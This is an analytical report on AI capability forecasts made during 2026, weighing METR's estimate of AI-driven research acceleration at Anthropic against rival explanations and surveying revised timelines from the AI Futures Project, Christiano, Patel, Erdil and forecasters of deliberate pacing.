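The strongest rival explanation is faster growth in the computation that researchers use to test ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in the computation used to train models but, as Tadepalli (2026) points out in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, not in the computation used for experiments. A company whose researchers have become more productive has good reason to give them more chips, because otherwise their extra ideas would have to wait to be tested.

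With the illustrative exponents, a modest increase in chips removes much of the need for uplift.

| Experimental computation, compared with the old trend | Labor uplift needed for progress 1.7 times as fast |
|---|---|
| On trend | 3.8 |
| 1.25 times | 2.7 |
| 1.5 times | 2.1 |
| 2 times | 1.3 |

*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) uses Greenblatt's weights to estimate that AI's share of the acceleration falls below 50% once Anthropic adds chips in proportion to uplift.

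For a forecast, it matters how much of an acceleration comes from AI and how much from more chips, even if AI arguably deserves credit for both because the company buys the chips to make use of AI's help. Better models can make researchers more productive again next year at little cost, but more chips cost money and must come from a supply that grows about 2.5-fold a year. An acceleration that depends half on chips will therefore be harder to repeat than one that comes from AI alone.

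Published figures can't yet show how much Anthropic added. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving customers. In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that AI companies publish how they divide their computing and how much of their research AI performs. Several years of such data from before and after October 2025 would do much to settle the question.

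Tadepalli also doubts that uplift can be very high, because of what it would imply about the company's choices. With Greenblatt's weights, a company with a sevenfold uplift should be willing to give up 91% of its experimental computation to keep its AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 30% of their team's computation to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2. With Greenblatt's weights (uplift^0.55 and computation^0.45), an uplift of about 1.3 would make up for that loss. With the illustrative exponents, the uplift would have to be 1.7.

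This is a better way to ask than having people name a multiple, since it makes them think about what they would give up. But the answers measure the gain over GPT-5.2, a capable model, rather than over no AI. If GPT-5.2 already made a researcher 1.5 times as productive, a further factor of 1.3 would bring the total to nearly 2. The survey also concerned OpenAI, where AI may help less than it does at Anthropic. It is evidence against an uplift of seven or 12, but an uplift of two or three is still quite plausible.

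Tadepalli also argues that if AI help now decided who makes the fastest progress, the companies with the best internal models should be pulling away. Instead, Google DeepMind had nearly caught up by November, although most people thought its internal models were weaker. However, catching up may be easier than leading, and public models don't show how large the gap is between the companies' internal models.

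The computing power available for experiments may also limit further speedup. Some economists had expected this bottleneck to be so tight that faster labor would hardly help. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks a doubling of the pace rules out this strong view but the bottleneck could still appear later. Some improvements may work only in very large models, and researchers could not find those without bigger training runs. If Tadepalli is right that extra chips caused much of the doubling, Anthropic's experience is weaker evidence against the economists' view than Davidson thinks.

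### A slow starting point

A speed-up can look large because progress was slow before. The blogger Nostalgebraist compared the two leading companies in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models did not speed up then, but began to improve about twice as fast in late 2025. The two changes look much alike, with steady progress before and after a sudden break.

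Nobody attributes OpenAI's acceleration to AI agents, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have made the same improvement in training a year later. The leading edge of the industry sped up only once, which fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 when it includes every developer. It also fits METR's view that causes other than AI mattered a good deal in late 2025.

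This explanation is weaker for the months since then, because reasoning training was no longer new by October 2026 and METR concluded, from evidence it couldn't publish, that AI was by then sustaining most of the faster pace. If Anthropic was catching up, its pace should now stay roughly constant, as OpenAI's did after 2024. The pace should instead keep rising as the models improve if AI is the main cause, unless ideas become harder to find at the same rate.

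### What the benchmarks leave out

METR limited its main conclusion to well-specified tasks, whose results somebody can grade. But much of a researcher's work depends on judgment, and AI still did badly at that in both Epoch AI's and METR's tests in autumn 2026.

If AI progress is twice as fast on gradable tasks but not on work that needs judgment, the date of an Automated Coder moves earlier by more than the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which needs good research taste. An index built from benchmarks hardly measures research taste. A faster pace at Anthropic also doesn't show that AI able to do AI research could soon do every other office job. Tadepalli notes that people who expect a long delay between those two abilities usually do so because data from other fields are hard to collect, and METR's investigation didn't examine that.

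The gap could close if research needs less taste than people think. A company that can run a hundred experiments in the time it once took to run ten can choose them less carefully, as long as it has enough chips. Anthropic's staff said that AI mainly helped human researchers, with early signs of it working more independently in some parts of model training.

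## 2026: forecasts move to 2027 and 2028, and the case against them

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts three times in 2026, each time to earlier dates. At the end of 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo had expected an Automated Coder (AC), an AI that could replace a leading company's programmers, in late 2029, and Eli Lifland in 2032. On November 10, 2026, they and their co-authors wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), which would replace the company's researchers as well, would probably arrive in 2027. Other well-known forecasters moved to similar dates within a week. Most of their critics accept that AI has become much better at AI research, but doubt that this will lead within a year or two to AI that outdoes experts in every field.

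### April: a faster trend and a lower bar

In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for the AC to mid-2028 and Lifland moved his to mid-2030, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Their medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), which matches the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, moved earlier by about a year and a half.

The main reasons concerned METR's time horizons, the length of task that AI can finish. METR's new set of tasks gave a faster trend than the old one, and new models such as Claude Opus 4.6 had kept up with the faster trend. Both forecasters had assumed that the horizon doubled every 5.5 months. Kokotajlo now assumed four months and Lifland 4.5. Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo enough that he cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three working years to one.

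The faster doubling brings the date forward more than the lower bar does. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of about one hour, and reaching three working years, or about 6,000 hours, would take 12.6 doublings. That is 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling, or 50 months at four. Lowering the bar to one working year as well reduces the total to 44 months. Kokotajlo's own date is earlier than this calculation implies because his forecast allows for doubling times that shorten.

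The other reasons were weaker. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release. Some researchers at AI companies kept saying that automated AI research was close. AI Futures Project argues that if nobody inside the companies expected an AC by 2029, that would be a good reason to doubt it, so it must be at least some evidence that a few insiders do expect one. The evidence is slight, because a large company will nearly always employ some optimists.

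### August: dating the Automated Coder by uplift

Nobody knows what time horizon an AC needs, so *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added two other methods in August. It gave the most weight to one based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies.

The method extends the growth of uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so subtracting one leaves only what AI adds. Programmers whose uplift rises from 1.25 to 1.5 work just 20% faster than before, but AI's contribution has doubled. If that contribution keeps doubling at a steady rate, then

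months until AC = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (uplift now − 1))

Kokotajlo's middle estimates were that the uplift from AI would be 2 in August 2026, that AI's contribution (the uplift minus 1) would double every five months, and that reaching the AC would require an uplift of 20. AI's contribution then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the AC arrives in about May 2028.

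All three inputs are judgments. For present uplift, Kokotajlo treated 1.04, the figure from METR's second trial with developers, as roughly the lowest plausible value. Anthropic's staff had reported an average of 4 in the spring, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had privately estimated 1.7 for AI research work as a whole. The doubling time came mostly from the same staff surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. AI's contribution, which is uplift minus 1, therefore rose twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Claude Mythos had arrived ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then raised it to five, partly because Lifland and Greenblatt thought growth was slower.

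The date depends heavily on how much AI helped in August:

| Uplift in August 2026 | AI's contribution doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 |
| 1.5 | February 2028 | October 2028 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | November 2027 | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | May 2027 | September 2027 |

The requirement matters much less. Raising it from 20 to 32, the middle value in the full AI Futures Model, delays the AC by only three and a half months. This is an advantage over time horizons, where nobody knows whether the requirement is a month or a century. But present uplift is hard to measure, and people have overestimated it before.

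The second new method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI developer's yearly revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The forecasters guessed how much a company would earn when it first had an AC, then used this trend to estimate when its models would be good enough to earn that much. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on prices, profit margins and how many chips a company sets aside for customers.

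Kokotajlo got nearly the same date from time horizons, uplift and revenue, and from the scenario in *AI 2027*. If events keep running at 75% of the scenario's pace, the AC arrives in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. He took this match as a reason for somewhat more confidence. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because one person chose the inputs for all three methods, and a good year for AI coding pushed up uplift, revenue and time horizons together.

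Brendan Halstead, a co-author forecasting for the first time, gave one of the few probabilities for 2030. With his inputs, the model produced a 70% chance of an AC by January 2030 and a nearly 90% chance by January 2035. He thought these figures were too confident and lowered them to 60% and 80%.

The authors also decided in August that all their forecasts would assume development goes as fast as is technically feasible. They had previously implied that they were allowing for government intervention and other non-technical delays, although some of them were not. Comparisons with their older dates are therefore slightly misleading, because some of those dates included time for such delays.

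### November: six routes to a Superhuman AI Researcher

Three months later the authors abandoned the August dates, mainly because of METR's investigation of Anthropic. Progress at 1.9 times the old pace, with AI causing about 80% of the acceleration, means that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Splitting the acceleration by multiplication (1.9^0.8) also gives about 1.7.

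Under METR's stated uncertainty, AI's part could be 1.24 if overall progress is only 1.3 times as fast, or 2.6 if it is three times as fast. Using the figure of 1.4 for models from all developers puts AI's part at 1.3. Lifland and colleagues based their forecast on 1.7, which they calculate is five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August they had judged AI's effect on research to be well behind the scenario.

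They dated the SAR in several ways:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's skill at choosing experiments keeps improving at the recent faster pace, with no further speed-up | July or September 2027 |
| Labor uplift | The uplift reported by staff keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI keeps taking over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
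| Uplift per point of capability | Each further point on the capabilities index adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Davidson's simple model | AI can keep accelerating its own progress through software alone | Sometime in 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only simulations in which AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast in November 2026 are right | February 2027 |

The two dates for research taste differ because only one allows for uncertainty about the inputs. The dates for uplift per point depend on whether AI was already speeding up research a year earlier.

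The first three methods leave out the feedback from better AI to faster research, so they give dates that are too late if the feedback is strong. But the second relies on what Anthropic's staff say about their own productivity. For the third, Anthropic's figures, cited by Patel (2026) in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, show that Claude "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February and more than 26% in August. Leading a task is still some way from doing it well enough that the company would dismiss the people involved, and the last tasks to be automated may be much harder than the first quarter.

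The filtered model gives the earliest date and needs the most caution. It keeps only the futures that match METR's result, out of the thousands that the August model could generate. Fewer than 4% matched, even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which were the most aggressive. In a typical remaining future, AI in September 2026 already chose experiments as well as the median researcher at an AI company, which is why the forecast date is so close. Preliminary results from P-Zero Research, which tests research taste, partly support this, because Claude Opus 5 did as well as human experts on tasks that can be checked. But tests by Epoch AI and METR in the autumn found AI's judgment much weaker on open-ended work. The filtered dates moved later when the futures also had to show AI making progress 1.2 times as fast in May, because the acceleration grew more slowly in the futures that met both conditions.

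After weighing all this, every author judged an SAR likely in 2027, and they gave probabilities of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

### A result the model had called unlikely

An acceleration of 1.7 is surprising because it is higher than the August figures imply. With Kokotajlo's inputs, coding uplift should have reached about 2.4 by early November, and uplift across all research work would be lower because AI helps less with other tasks. The simple formulas that convert uplift into overall progress require an uplift of 2.6 to 3.8 to produce an acceleration of 1.7. Ajeya Cotra's rough estimate of the required uplift, which allows for more obstacles, is about 10.

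When a reported result had less than a 4% chance according to a model, either the model or the measurement may be wrong. Suppose a forecaster starts at 4% and thinks METR was ten times as likely to report such a figure if it was true as if it was false. The chance that it is true rises to only 29%. A forecaster who trusted the model less and started at 15% would end at 64%. Lifland and colleagues treat the model as wrong. That is reasonable, because the model was less than a year old and they had listed several things it left out, but it relies heavily on an estimate whose best evidence Anthropic has redacted. They could not determine why the model was wrong, and they published in a hurry, warning that the new calculations might contain errors.

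Mowshowitz criticizes the revision for a different reason. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months, so he thinks people who changed their minds in November were correcting an earlier failure to listen. He puts the chance of an SAR in 2027 at somewhat below 50%. Without a slowdown, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome when it is only a serious possibility.

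### Christiano, Patel, Legg and Hassabis

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, previously ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and recently joined OpenAI's board. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), a podcast interview published on November 16, he put the chance of superintelligence within one year at "maybe a 1/3" if companies do not slow down. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI so much better than humans at almost everything that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it.

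Christiano's figure covers only one year, but it can be extrapolated to 2030. If the chance of superintelligence stayed at a third every year, the total by November 2030 would be 80%. The yearly chance should probably fall, since a year without superintelligence would suggest that the remaining obstacles are harder than they looked. If it halved each year, the total would still be 51%. Neither total is Christiano's own forecast.

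Dwarkesh Patel's change of mind is more striking because in 2025 he gave one of the best-known arguments for later dates. Early in 2026 he would still have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. In November he wrote that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and that AI at least as good as the best experts in every field would follow by 2030, possibly in 2027.

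Patel's main reason comes from mathematics. AI solved famous problems by trying enormous numbers of approaches and connecting ideas from distant fields, but it showed little sign that it could ask deep new questions. That may disappoint mathematicians, since the point of their subject is understanding, but an AI company mostly wants methods that improve its models and doesn't much care why they work. Patel gives the example of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Many of its ingredients were known before 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, thinks somebody could have put them together two years earlier. A system that keeps combining known ideas might find many such inventions.

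The comparison has a weak point, because researchers need chips to test a new training method, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Patel's argument therefore supports fast progress mainly on ideas that researchers can test on small models.

One reader told Patel that anybody who used AI in a real job every day would know it was nowhere near this good. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely agrees about today's models. He still thinks their poor ability to learn limits them at work, and that it is a mistake to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate office jobs. But he now expects automated researchers to solve the learning problem, so he thinks the poor performance of office assistants in 2026 is little evidence of what AI will be able to do in 2029.

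The leaders of Google DeepMind give similar dates for easier or vaguer targets. On November 25 co-founder Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). He means an AI agent that can do the kinds of mental work people typically can, so it need not match experts. Demis Hassabis, who leads the company, expects AGI within two to three years, The Free Press Journal reported in October in *'It's Soon'* (2026). He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, which is a higher bar than Legg's. He has suggested testing for it by training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity.

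These forecasts are not independent. Patel, Christiano, and Lifland and colleagues all published within eleven days of METR's report. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, worked with Patel on much of the essay. If METR's estimate of AI's contribution turns out to be far too high, several of these dates will move later together.

### From AI research to everything else

Karthik Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings but later decided that people were reading too much into them. One of his objections is that METR studied only AI research, while TED-AI must also match the best lawyers, engineers, doctors and managers. The AI Futures Model treats TED-AI as a further step in AI research after the SAR, so in the model, faster research automatically brings it closer. Tadepalli points out that people who expect late dates usually reject this assumption, and that METR's findings provide no evidence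 for or against it.

The assumption has a large effect on the forecast. Suppose someone gives an SAR a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 and TED-AI a 45% chance of arriving before 2028. They are assuming that TED-AI would follow the SAR before the end of the year in three cases out of four. A sceptic might agree about AI research and accept the 60%, but think TED-AI would follow that quickly in only one case out of five. The sceptic would then give TED-AI a 12% chance of arriving before 2028.

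The reason for expecting a delay is that AI needs large amounts of data, which is harder to collect in other fields than in coding. Even a brilliant automated researcher might have to wait months to learn whether a decision about running a hospital was good. Kokotajlo replies that an SAR would work on this weakness. He argues in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a podcast discussion from November 27, that current limits such as the need for huge amounts of data would "melt away" fairly quickly once AI automates research, leaving systems that learn from all sorts of experience as flexibly as people do.

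Humans show that learning from little data is possible, so the reply is a good one over five or ten years, but it is weaker over a few months. Somebody has to find the method, train a large model with it and let the model gain experience in fields where feedback is slow. For TED-AI to arrive before 2028, all of that would have to happen in whatever part of 2027 remains after the SAR arrives.

Tadepalli also doubts the 1.7 figure. He calculates that the uplift implied by OpenAI's survey of its own researchers would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, though he expects the true speedup to be slightly higher. A forecaster who accepts this has little reason to move away from the August dates, which put the AC in 2028.

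### Can software alone feed the loop?

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives the clearest numerical forecast from a sceptic. He thinks his main disagreement with Kokotajlo and Christiano is about a "software-only singularity". In that scenario, the supply of chips stays fixed and the supply of real-world data stays roughly fixed. Better AI uses both more efficiently to do AI research, which produces still better AI, and this loop continues long enough to make something like ten years of progress in six months.

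Erdil told Patel that this was 10% to 20% likely over the next three years. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%. When the AI Futures Project ran its model in December 2025, each doubling of research ability took less time than the last in 38% of simulations, which is between the two estimates. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, though that is a harder target than TED-AI.

METR's result doesn't show which of them is right. AI could double the pace of research once and the loop could still stall, because the next improvement might be harder to find or need chips that nobody has. Kokotajlo and Erdil can also agree about most of what AI will do in 2027. Erdil expects systems that can beat any video game on Steam, a large online games store, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed.

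On the podcast, the two men agreed more than Patel had expected. Both thought that even a 20% chance of AI outperforming every human expert before 2029 made a workable plan necessary. For a government, the difference between 20% and 50% may matter less than the difference between 20% and the near-zero chance that many people still assume.

Patel also told Christiano that if AI progress has doubled, it is odd that AI revenue growth is slowing. Revenue can lag behind capability for ordinary reasons, such as a shortage of chips to serve customers. But the AI Futures Project used revenue in August as evidence for an early AC, so slower growth should count at least a little against it.

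### How far general scepticism goes

Many people reject the early dates simply because the claim is so extraordinary, without having any view on research taste or chip supply. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) examines how much this attitude can justify. Williams calls the position "responsible AI scepticism". A responsible sceptic accepts that AI is improving fast and that machines could in principle match people, but doubts that AI will soon automate its own development, become far more capable than humans and transform the world shortly afterwards. Williams sympathizes with this view and counts the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan among those who hold it.

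One general reason for doubt is that predictions of this kind usually fail. The world has gone through two economic transitions on this scale, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, in around 10,000 years. From that rate alone, a rough estimate of the chance of another in any given four years is about 1 in 1,250. Raising that to even odds takes very strong evidence.

But some of that evidence already exists. The base rate comes from centuries when nobody was trying to build machines that could replace human thought. In 2026 AI helped a mathematician prove the Riemann hypothesis and finished programming tasks that take people a week. A sceptic who in 2022 would have called those events too extraordinary to expect has to adjust that rule before using it now. Williams notes that people who forecast early dates have the better record on capabilities. For example, a scenario Kokotajlo wrote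 in 2021 for the years up to 2026 has held up surprisingly well.

Williams concludes that none of the sceptical arguments is decisive. At most, they show that believers overestimate speed and scale, and that AI might improve itself more slowly, stay uneven for longer and change society more gradually than they expect. A forecast for 2030 depends heavily on speed, so on Williams's account a sceptic can reasonably expect nothing transformative by then, but can't treat the possibility as too small to plan for.

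### If companies or governments slow down

Nearly all the early dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, but several of the people who publish them want it slowed. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can control the resulting systems and stop others from stealing them. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) reports that he gives even odds of disaster if companies develop AI as fast as they can. Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic has published a second essay on pacing frontier AI, which sets out what legislation should include and what Anthropic has done on its own.

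A panel of professional forecasters at the Swift Centre has produced the best estimate of how much difference this will make. The funder Macroscopic Ventures asked them how likely deliberate pacing, whether voluntary or compulsory, was to delay TED-AI by various lengths of time. Oscar reports in *Expert forecasters estimate a 19% chance of deliberate pacing delaying TED-AI* that together they gave a 19% chance of a delay of a year or more. The median predicted delay was about four months and the average about eight. The results appeared on December 8.

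Oscar added these delays to the AI Futures Project's November forecasts, which moved the median dates for TED-AI seven to nine months later. That shift is close to the average delay rather than the median delay because the possible arrival dates are spread over years. A long delay is unlikely, but it would move many of those dates from before the old median to after it.

Some of the forecasters thought companies' existing safety measures might already have delayed AI by a month. Four forecasters put the chance that governments would force a delay that long at 25% to 30%, and four put it at 55% to 70%. The lower group tended to expect AI sooner, which would leave governments less time to act. The forecasters thought that American states were more likely than Congress to try to force a delay but less able to cause a long one, and that federal action would need the president's support or two-thirds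 of both chambers.

Long delays are harder to achieve. A voluntary slowdown has to include every company near the frontier, which probably requires government action, and governments are more likely to act after AI has caused a catastrophe. The forecasters also disagreed about how fast China would catch up if only the United States slowed down. Their estimates of the chance that a one-year delay would stretch to two ranged from 17% to 80%. Multiplied by the panel's 19% chance of a one-year delay, these estimates give a two-year delay a chance of about 3% to 15%.

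Oscar assumed that pacing is equally likely no matter when TED-AI would otherwise arrive, but expects that later dates would leave more time for laws. The adjustment is therefore probably too large for arrival in 2027 and too small for 2029 or 2030. An eight-month delay greatly reduces the chance of TED-AI before 2028. For anyone who expects TED-AI in 2027 or 2028, it reduces the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 much less, because most of the delayed arrivals still fall before then.

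### Forecasts at the end of 2026

The table lists recent forecasts roughly from the earliest to the latest. The first four rows assume no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | Event | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | SAR: AI that replaces a leading company's AI researchers | November 2026 | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | TED-AI: AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028 |
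| Christiano | AI much better than humans at almost everything | November 2026 | About one in three within a year |
| Mowshowitz | SAR | November 2026 | Somewhat under 50% in 2027 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI": typical human cognitive abilities | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | October 2026 | Within two to three years |
| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | November 2026 | By 2030 |
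| Metaculus users | AI that passes four tests, including a long Turing test and robotics | About summer 2026 | Median November 2030 |
| 80,000 Hours | AI better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks | October 2026 | Over 50% by 2035 |
| Erdil | AI more competent than any human expert | November 2026 | About 20% before 2029 |
| Erdil | Full automation | November 2026 | Median 2040 |
| Superforecasters on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel | AI on sale that outdoes very good professionals in all office work | Spring 2026 | Median 2047, if it arrives this century (80% likely) |
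| Experts on the same panel | The same | Spring 2026 | Median 2050, if it arrives this century (80% likely); very roughly 7% by the end of 2030 |
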